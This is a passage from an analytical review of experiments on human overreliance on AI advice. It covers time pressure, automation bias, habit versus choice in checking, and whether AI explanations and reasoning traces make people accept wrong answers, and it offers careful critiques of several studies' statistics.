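The pattern isn't consistent, however. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) compares 280 estimates made under time pressure with 280 made without it in an experiment with AI assistance in pathology. Average reliance on the AI was 0.55 with time pressure and 0.49 without, on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the AI) to 1 (full agreement). The difference is small, but it points towards more deference under time pressure.

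Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the time limit and the explanation. About 300 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another saw highlighted words, and a third read a reason written by ChatGPT, which had to justify whatever verdict it received.

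Everyone earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but on a third of the reviews they had to answer within 30 seconds to get it. Time pressure had the worst effect on the group that read written reasons. They became less likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, and less likely to correct a wrong answer when its advice was right (p < .01 for each, uncorrected for multiple tests).

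Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But the results suggest that haste made people worse at telling good advice from bad, since simply deferring more would also have led them to accept more of the right advice. This interpretation is uncertain, because the researchers' fuller statistical model showed a clear effect only on how often people kept their right answers.

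In another condition, people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People working alone detect these fake reviews only about 55% of the time, and ChatGPT's reasons contained little they could verify, so they had little to check in the extra time.

### Supervising a convoy

People who supervise machines in real time often have to divide their attention between several tasks. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this in a US Army report, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Each of their 60 participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three half-hour missions. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, answered questions about the situation and received a message roughly every 30 seconds.

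The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20, which differed in how much of the agent's reasoning they saw.

| What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 19% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 44% |

Adding a reason to the agent's suggestions greatly reduced overreliance (p = .001), but adding the age of the information brought much of it back (p = .016). Operators could compare the reason with their commander's messages about whether a reported hazard was still there. For example, if the agent's reason was to avoid fog and the commander had reported that the fog was gone, the operator could see that the suggestion was wrong.

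The age of the information was harder to use, because an operator who learns that a report is four hours old still has to judge whether it is true. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity made people more likely to go along with the agent. Eye movements analyzed in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) suggest that people who saw the most information were probably overwhelmed by it, while those who saw no reasoning were probably complacent. Both groups accepted many wrong suggestions, but they may have needed different kinds of help.

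People who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. When they did accept one, they took about 6 seconds to decide, compared with 8 in the other groups. The researchers had expected quick decisions to be a sign of complacency, but these results show that decision time is a poor measure of how well someone has checked.

In a second experiment, operators also received information about the alternative route, and seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on overreliance. This may be because they could compare the routes themselves, although individual differences also mattered more in that experiment.

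The convoy experiments didn't put a strict time limit on the decisions. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, which they all did, and the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it. The results are therefore about divided attention and the amount of information on the screen. An operator who had to decide while the convoy kept moving might not have time to check even a short reason.

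### What a countdown leaves out

Swaroop and colleagues chose at random who would see timers, so their second experiment is good evidence that a countdown can cause overreliance. But the groups with timers averaged 41 to 55 seconds per puzzle when the screen allowed at least 60, and the hurried participants in Haduong and Smith's experiment used about 20 of their 30 seconds. Participants in both experiments were responding more to a feeling of haste than to an actual lack of time. A doctor in an emergency room, by contrast, may have no time to check even if they stay calm.

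Participants also lost no points for mistakes. Giving an alien the wrong medicine scored zero, the same as leaving the puzzle undone. In the earlier calculation, making one error cancel out three right answers raised the longest time worth spending on a check from 10 seconds to 160. The wrong medicine can kill a real patient, so doctors may have good reason to check in situations where these participants did not. But delay can also harm a patient, and a doctor may have to start treatment before the check is complete.

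The puzzle's rules were new to participants, and all the information they needed was on the screen. An experienced doctor, by contrast, may recognise a wrong diagnosis without working through the explanation. The AI's explanation was also easy to verify, and Swaroop and colleagues note that other explanations may give different results. If explanations took longer to check, time pressure might increase overreliance even more.

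The lasting effect of the timers may matter in workplaces where busy and quiet periods alternate. If people keep working quickly after a rush, they may go on accepting answers unchecked when they have time to check them. The experiment took less than an hour, so it doesn't show whether such a habit would persist after a break or a night's sleep.

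## Is accepting the machine's answer a choice or a habit?

On the cost-benefit account, people who accept a wrong answer have in some sense decided that checking it wasn't worth the effort. On an older account, people usually accept a machine's answer by default, without deciding anything, and start to think about it only if something looks wrong. If people are choosing, an easier check or a larger reward should lead them to check more, but people acting out of habit may not even notice that the check has become easier.

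### Automation bias

The older account comes largely from research on aircraft cockpits. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. These participants did worse at monitoring than those who had only the instruments. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

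Psychologists call this automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the full definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe the bias as using automated cues in place of vigilantly seeking and processing information. It leads to two types of error. Suppose an AI flags suspicious invoices for an accountant. Overlooking a fraudulent invoice because the AI didn't flag it is an omission error, while rejecting a genuine invoice because the AI flagged it is a commission error. Accepting a wrong answer that comes with an explanation is also a commission error. Explanations can do little about omission errors, because a system that raises no alarm gives no explanation either.

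Even the original account leaves room for choice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes a passage in which Skitka and colleagues argue that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to look for other information. That could describe someone who never thinks of looking, or someone who thinks of it and decides not to bother.

### How correct answers train people to stop looking

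Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine less and less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it arises when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't eliminate it. They argue that automation bias also depends on where people direct their attention.

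A reliable AI gives people little reason to keep checking its answers. If it is right 80% of the time, there is only a 1% chance that 20 checks in a row will find no errors. At 95% accuracy the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Most people who check a very accurate system will therefore do many checks without finding an error. If each fruitless check makes the next one a little less likely, they gradually stop checking. They then find no more errors, so nothing prompts them to start again.

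*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates this kind of learning with a network of simple learning units. It reproduces several experimental findings, including that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks to do, and their shift is nearly over.

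Someone who carefully weighed the evidence would also come to check a reliable system less, but more slowly than someone acting out of habit. In Lijo's example, a worker needed to see 352 drafts without an error before it made sense to stop checking. A habit of accepting drafts unchecked could form after a few dozen.

### When the bias appears

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies of automation bias. They found that it occurred even when people had only one task, although it was usually thought to require several tasks at once. The single task typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a machine, and had high verification complexity, meaning that checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. They concluded that automation bias is linked to cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited capacity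 to think.

Verification complexity is close to what Fok and Weld call verification cost, which links the two accounts. On the cost-benefit account, overreliance increases when checking is harder because people decide it isn't worth the effort. But a person who is already mentally overloaded may fall back on the machine's answer without deciding anything. So the finding that people accept more wrong answers when checking is harder doesn't show that they are choosing to defer.

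There is little evidence that more demanding tasks increase automation bias. Lyell and Coiera note that few of the studies they reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which the bias appeared as expected, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made it worse.

### What each account predicts

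The two accounts make different predictions about four changes, at least in their pure forms.

| Change | If people are choosing | If people are acting out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | They check more | Little changes unless something reminds them of the stakes |
| Easier checks | They check more | Little changes unless the error catches their eye |
| More practice with the AI | They check as much as its accuracy justifies | They check less after a run of right answers, and don't resume if the AI gets worse |
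| A person who enjoys thinking | Checks more, because the effort is less of a burden | Behaves much like anyone else |

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that people defer without thinking. It calls adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", which bypasses both intuition and deliberate reasoning. It distinguishes this from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

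Their three experiments used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

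In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation. People asked it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they asked and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

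| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who could use the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

The 79.8% overstates how much people surrendered, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Those who asked and received a wrong answer were right at most 20.2% of the time. If they would otherwise have matched the 45.8% that people scored alone, the wrong advice led to about 26 more wrong answers per 100. They would have gotten the other 54 or so wrong without the chatbot.

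Shaw and Nave also classify people by their answers, not by how they reached them. They count anyone who follows wrong advice as surrendering, and anyone who rejects it and solves the puzzle as offloading. Someone who thought hard, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as surrendering. The experiments therefore can't establish whether people had stopped thinking, though they do show that people's accuracy depends heavily on the chatbot's.

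### Do higher stakes make people check?

The third of these experiments had 450 participants. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they asked for, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. This fits the cost-benefit account, and a bonus had also reduced overreliance in the mazes.

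However, the same people also became much better at solving puzzles alone.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (one puzzle each) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

With a wrong chatbot available, people in both groups gave a little over a quarter fewer right answers than they would have given alone (28% fewer without the bonus and feedback, 29% fewer with them). People who got the bonus and feedback tried harder and knew more answers, but there is no sign that wrong advice did proportionally less damage. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot made mistakes.

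Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested a different kind of caution, declining to answer. They asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them respond "I don't know". The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

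| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes announced once (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder before every question (843) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically (853) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

When AI advice was available, people almost never said they didn't know. Financial stakes had no significant effect on this when the researchers announced them only once (p = .700), but they did when a reminder appeared before every question (p < .001). This fits the idea that people act out of habit until something makes them stop and think. But only the experiment without reminders asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged them to guess. Even in that experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4, so they had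 not ignored the stakes.

Answering made financial sense only for someone who was more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these three experiments, people with AI advice and money at stake were right about 17% of the time and lost roughly 6 cents per question. But their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100. If we treat that as their estimated chance of being right, they expected to gain almost 5 cents per question. Answering was reasonable given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the AI. So losing money on bad advice doesn't by itself show that people failed to weigh their choice.

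### Do easier checks help?

The bat-and-ball puzzle takes a few seconds to check with simple addition. If people deferred mainly because checking was hard, they should have caught most of the chatbot's wrong answers. They didn't, possibly because the wrong answer felt right and they saw nothing to check. This is consistent with the cost-benefit account, since a check seems worthless to someone who is already sure, but it would mean that the ease of checking matters much less than what makes people suspicious.

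Making the AI's answers harder to check also had little effect on how often people followed them. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second countdown made people worse at the puzzles. But when they asked the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the countdown.

In the maze experiments, highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance, which remains the best evidence that making answers easier to check helps. But people can notice a highlighted path running through a wall without having decided to check it, so habit could also explain the reduction. It is harder to explain by habit why people gave up pay to get the highlighted path.

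In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people thought about an AI's explanations by measuring whether they learned from them while making decisions about nutrition. People who received a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but did not learn. Those who received only the explanation, and had to work out the answer themselves, made better decisions and also learned. People were evidently able to use the explanations, but did not need to when they were given the answer. They could have skipped the explanation because they judged that it had nothing more to offer, or because they had stopped looking once they had an answer.

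### People who enjoy thinking

People with a high need for cognition should find checking less burdensome, so the cost-benefit account predicts that they will overrely less. The evidence is mixed. In the alien puzzles, answers to personality questions, including some about need for cognition, did not significantly predict overreliance, and the maze experiments were inconclusive.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI. They found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with a low and a high need for cognition. Both groups paid most attention to the application's details, then to the explanations. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less in complex tasks. Loan decisions are also a weak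 test of its effect, because thinking harder about an explanation can't establish whether someone will repay.

Thinking does help with Shaw and Nave's puzzles. In their first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition asked the chatbot less often and did better on puzzles where it was wrong. But once they had asked, they were not reliably less likely to follow wrong advice (p = .410). Their advantage seems to have come mainly from doing the puzzles themselves, which is a sensible choice for someone who enjoys them. In the second experiment, need for cognition did not significantly predict either asking the chatbot or following its advice.

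When Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments, people who enjoyed thinking (a trait called need for cognition) or scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject wrong advice and solve the puzzle. Trust in AI made a larger difference, in the opposite direction. The gap in accuracy between puzzles with right and wrong advice grew much more with trust (an odds ratio of 2.81) than it shrank with need for cognition (0.83).

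Personality is a poor guide to whether people accept the machine's answer by choice or by habit. Someone who has enjoyed puzzles since childhood may check answers out of habit, without weighing the effort.

### The same people, every time

If people weighed each answer separately, most should check some answers and not others. *The Decision to Verify* recorded which websites 199 people visited while they used a chatbot to answer six questions, three of which it got wrong.

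| Questions on which a person checked a source other than AI | People |
|---|---|
| All six | 82 |
| Some | 54 |
| None | 63 |

Almost three-quarters of participants checked the chatbot's answers either every time or never. If each person had been equally likely to check or not check each answer, only about 3 people would have checked all six and about 3 would have checked none. People checked about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (p = .922), and their checking didn't change noticeably as they went along (p = .560).

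When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said that they checked in certain circumstances, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Only 54 varied what they did, at least with sources other than AI. Some of the others may have had a condition for checking that all six questions happened to meet. But people may also think they are weighing each case when they are mostly repeating what they did before. One participant acknowledged the habit: "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

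This doesn't rule out choice. People checked more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot (p = .007), so some of them were judging individual answers. Every question carried the same 10 pence reward, so someone who weighed each one might still make the same decision all six times, though the questions varied in difficulty, which makes that less likely. Participants had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, which may have made some check more than usual.

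How much people relied on the AI was also fairly stable within a session of the alien puzzles. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether this was a lasting habit or just how people chose to approach one paid task.

### When an old decision becomes a habit

A habit can start out as a sensible choice. Suppose someone checks a chatbot's answers to everyday questions for a month and finds that nearly all of them are right. They stop checking, which saves time at little risk. A year later they are asking it about tax law, where its mistakes are more common and more costly. If they still don't check, the habit account explains why, even though the cost-benefit account explains why they first stopped.

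Most of the experiments above can't distinguish these stages, because they measured people's behaviour at one point, after years of using other software. A better test would change the situation after people had settled into a routine, as researchers do when they study habits in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full. If it keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit, because it no longer wants the food.

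Researchers could test this with an AI by giving people several weeks of accurate answers, then either telling them it had become less accurate or raising the reward for catching errors. People who were accepting the answers by choice would start checking at once, while those doing so out of habit would carry on as before, at least until they ran into a mistake. The closest existing evidence is the lasting effect of the timers in the alien puzzles, although practice may account for some of it.

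The most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that people do weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, but far less often than they receive answers. They respond to money and to how much effort a check takes, so accepting the machine's answer isn't purely a habit. But they often respond weakly, sometimes only after a reminder, and many treat every answer alike, so it isn't purely a choice either.

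## Can an explanation that nobody checks raise trust by itself?

An explanation that people don't check can't help them catch a wrong answer. It might have no effect on deference, so that people accept about as many wrong answers as they would without it, or it might make the answer more convincing, so that they accept more. An explanation with no effect only wastes some of the reader's time, but if it makes wrong answers more convincing, people would be safer if the AI gave its answer alone. The written maze directions did not noticeably increase overreliance, which supports the first possibility.

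To decide between the two claims, researchers have to compare how many wrong answers people accept with an explanation and without one. Finding that people trust the AI more isn't enough, and neither is finding that they agree with it more often, because the extra answers they accept may be right.

Much of the evidence for the stronger claim is about trust. Researchers call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but no useful content. For example, a meal planner might recommend a recipe "because our algorithm selected it for you". *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites Eiband and colleagues (2019), who found that placebic explanations could increase trust. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a similar finding by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), whose participants overestimated a language model's accuracy when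 they saw its default explanations. Length might add to the effect. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, cite older persuasion research in which people relying on mental shortcuts accepted longer, more elaborate messages more readily.

### What a good explanation suggests about its author

Someone who can't follow a page of calculus may still conclude that whoever wrote it knows calculus. The explanation then works as a signal of competence. This is often a fair inference when the author is human, because it is hard to write a convincing page of calculus without understanding it.

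A good-looking explanation is evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse-looking explanations. Suppose an AI gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its explanation looks good for 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Of the 150 answers with a good-looking explanation, 90 are right, so a reader who sees one can raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 60%. If the explanation looks good for 90 of the wrong answers too, the estimate should stay at 50%. A reader who still takes a good-looking explanation as a sign of a right answer will then accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

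Palod and colleagues suspect that language models create this second situation. A reasoning trace resembles the step-by-step work of a human expert, so readers may assume the answer is right. Developers also train models to write responses that people approve of, which may make the models' justifications satisfying whether or not the answer is correct.

### Exam problems that the readers couldn't solve

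Palod and colleagues tested this on 125 high school graduates from Prolific, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted participants who had enough schooling to engage with an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

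The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth group read a justification by another language model instructed to explain why the answer was correct. The last group read that model's arguments for and against the answer.

These formats read very differently. For one calculus problem, the trace contained a derivation of a symmetry rule, an expression of doubt ("But wait"), a second derivation of the rule and then notes on how to format the answer. The one-sided justification was a tidy derivation. R1 had solved this problem correctly, so the arguments against its answer could only describe mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying the symmetry rule.

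| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Difference | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
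| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is the last column of the table. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, so their figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They acknowledge this result in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in all five.

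Overreliance did not rise with the traces either. People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with a trace and 54.2% without one. With a one-sided justification, they accepted 58.0%, which is 3.8 points more than without a trace.

False trust can fall even if people catch no more errors. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with a trace accepted 75 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong (54 of 129). People without an explanation accepted the same share of the wrong answers but fewer of the right ones, so a larger share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

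The researchers also write that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was just as wide among people who saw the raw traces. Overall accuracy was about 60% in both groups, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. People who read the summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

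The significance tests in the appendix all compare another group with the group that read arguments for and against. None compares traces or one-sided justifications with no explanation, the comparison needed to test the claim about false trust. People accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided justification than with arguments on both sides (odds ratio 1.73, p = .017). People who saw only the answer were less accurate than those who read both sides (odds ratio 0.72, p = .032). The researchers report no correction for making four comparisons on each measure, and a simple one would leave neither result significant.

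We can roughly estimate the missing comparison from the published rates. If we treat every judgment as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of a trace on overreliance runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. The interval for the one-sided justification runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person judged several answers. The experiment is therefore consistent with the milder claim, but it can't rule out a substantial increase in overreliance. The increase in accepted right answers is better supported. For the trace, it is about 15 points, with a rough interval from 2 to 28.

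Participants rated their knowledge of each problem beforehand. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they judged 58.9% of the answers correctly when they saw the trace and 46.7% when they saw only the answer. One possible explanation is that R1's traces looked more confused when they led to a wrong answer. On problems participants said they could solve immediately, they did better without a trace (80.0% compared with 63.6%). These subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, and some participants may have looked up answers, which the researchers couldn't prevent.

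### Accepting what seems helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They called 83.0% of the one-sided justifications helpful, the highest rating, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But the model that wrote the justifications was given only R1's answer, with no information about how R1 had reached it.

The ratings also show how much acceptance depended on the impression an explanation made. The table below covers the 200 judgments in the group that saw traces, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

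| The reader called the trace | Judgments | AI was right | Reader accepted the answer | Reader accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 113 | 55% | 87% | 84% |
| Unhelpful | 87 | 44% | 36% | 22% |

When people called a trace helpful, the AI was right 11 percentage points more often, but people accepted its answer 51 points more often. We would expect this if people treat a good explanation as a sign of competence and give that sign too much weight.

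Traces may have left average overreliance unchanged because readers accepted wrong answers when the trace impressed them and rejected them when it didn't, so the two effects cancelled out. The same calculation for one-sided justifications gives a smaller contrast. People accepted 60% of the wrong answers whose justification they called helpful and 50% of those whose justification they called unhelpful. But they called only 17% of the justifications unhelpful, so few of them put people off.

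People rated the explanations after judging the answers, so the ratings can't prove that the impression caused the judgment. Someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong may have called its explanation unhelpful for that reason.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

Readers of the exam answers had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the explanation. Chen and colleagues instead studied people who had important information that the AI lacked. They asked 752 people to play hiring managers and predict whether each job candidate would be hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience, the same information the AI had. After that, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

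People made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final prediction. Each correct prediction earned 7.5 cents, and nobody learned during the task whether their predictions were right. One group saw the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw a single line of reasoning appear word by word, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same conclusion.

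| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People became less willing to follow the AI once they knew more than it did, but the drop was smaller if they could see its reasoning. In the second half of the task, seeing either kind of reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about 4 points (p < .001 for each). People had already committed to an answer by then, so they weren't just adopting the first answer they saw.

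Long reasoning had about the same effect as brief reasoning. This counts against the idea that length alone impresses people, at least when the shorter version is already a complete argument. The longer version also added two more ways of reaching the same conclusion, which readers could have taken as extra evidence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning makes people trust the AI too much and neglect what they know. The smaller gains in accuracy fit this conclusion but aren't conclusive, because a gain can be smaller when people finish lower or when they start higher. A higher start may apply here, since the researchers say that reasoning brought modest gains in accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. For example, if one group improves from 60% to 78% and another from 62% to 77%, the second group's gain is 3 points smaller, with 1 point due to finishing lower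 and 2 points due to starting higher.

The published agreement rates also combine agreement with right and wrong recommendations. The AI was less accurate than people who knew the third rating, so some of the extra agreement was probably with wrong recommendations. We can't tell how much, so overreliance could have risen by more or less than the 4 points.

People may also agree with an AI more often because its explanation draws their attention away from the case, even if they don't trust it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice large errors. In the hiring task, someone reading the AI's argument about education and experience may have thought less about personality fit.

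### Does it help to sound persuasive?

If explanations raise trust by being convincing, more persuasive ones should raise it more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, while others also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

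Compared with showing the prediction alone, neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance on the AI (p = .03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was less certain (p < .09), and reliance appeared to taper off with extremely persuasive ones. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. The extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. They also slowed people's decisions, even though timing started only after the full explanation had appeared.

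So a plain explanation can increase reliance even when it isn't designed to persuade. It is less clear whether it increases overreliance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, and that people with explanations seemed worse at telling which predictions to follow. They show this pattern in a chart without a formal test.

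Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help (p = .44), which may seem to confirm that people followed more wrong predictions. But a simple calculation shows why it doesn't. When there are two options, accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it always makes a person correct, and accepting a wrong one always makes them incorrect. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the change in a person's accuracy is therefore

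*a* × (rise in right answers accepted) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in wrong answers accepted).

If people agreed 5 points more often with both the right and the wrong predictions of an AI that is right 70% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per kind of help could easily miss a change that small. The flat accuracy is therefore compatible with an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong predictions, or with a rise mainly on wrong ones.

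These participants also learned after every choice whether they had been right, so they had regular reminders that the AI made mistakes. Explanations still made them follow it more. However, they received a flat $5, so they had no financial reason to be careful.

### Used cars and false confirmation

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* seems to support a more favourable view of explanations. Its 240 participants, who had all bought or evaluated used cars before, judged whether asking prices were reasonable. They saw photographs and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct for 75% of the cars. Half of them also read a short explanation of the advice.

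People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without (p = .007). They overrode wrong advice 2.3 percentage points less often with explanations, but this difference was not significant. By the formula above, overall accuracy rose by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 points.

With explanations, people accepted more right advice and slightly more wrong advice, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two effects (p = .404). The 95% interval for wrong advice ran from about 4 points less overreliance to about 8 points more. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the experiment had three times as many chances to detect a change on right advice. The researchers warn against interpreting the result as better judgment.

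Another part of the same experiment gives stronger evidence that information unrelated to whether an answer is correct can increase overreliance. Half of the participants saw the AI's overall advice on each price along with two other verdicts from the AI, one based only on the car's photographs and the other only on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was no sign that the advice was correct.

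| The two verdicts | What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed (overreliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Overall advice only | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Both verdicts as well | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | Overall advice only | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed | Both verdicts as well | 69.4% | 53.3% |

People followed more of the advice, right or wrong, when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, but seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect. The difference between the two effects was significant (p < .001), although the exact rates for wrong advice are based on only eight cars in each half of the table.

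People had some reason to take agreement as confirmation, since two mechanics who inspect a car separately and reach the same verdict are more believable than one. But these verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice, and participants received no feedback that might have taught them to ignore the agreement. The longer reasoning in the hiring experiment similarly combined three arguments from one model for the same conclusion, though participants did not agree with it noticeably more than with a single argument.

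### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Explanations made people follow the AI more in the hiring task, the student and income predictions and the used-car task, and Palod and colleagues found that people accepted more right answers. The experiments differ on whether explanations also lead people to accept more wrong answers. In the exam experiment, the change in overreliance ranged from a fall of 7.3 points with arguments for and against to a rise of 3.8 points with one-sided justifications. In the used-car experiment, overreliance was 2.3 points higher with explanations. Other studies that these papers cite also disagree. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues found that feature-importance explanations led people to adopt more right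 advice without making them worse at overriding wrong advice.

Small samples account for some of the disagreement. An experiment would need about 2,400 judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in overreliance from 54% to 58%. Palod and colleagues had about 100, and the used-car experiment had 480 with explanations and 480 without. Both could miss a rise of a few points, so neither shows that explanations are harmless. Their results do make a very large rise unlikely for the explanations they tested.

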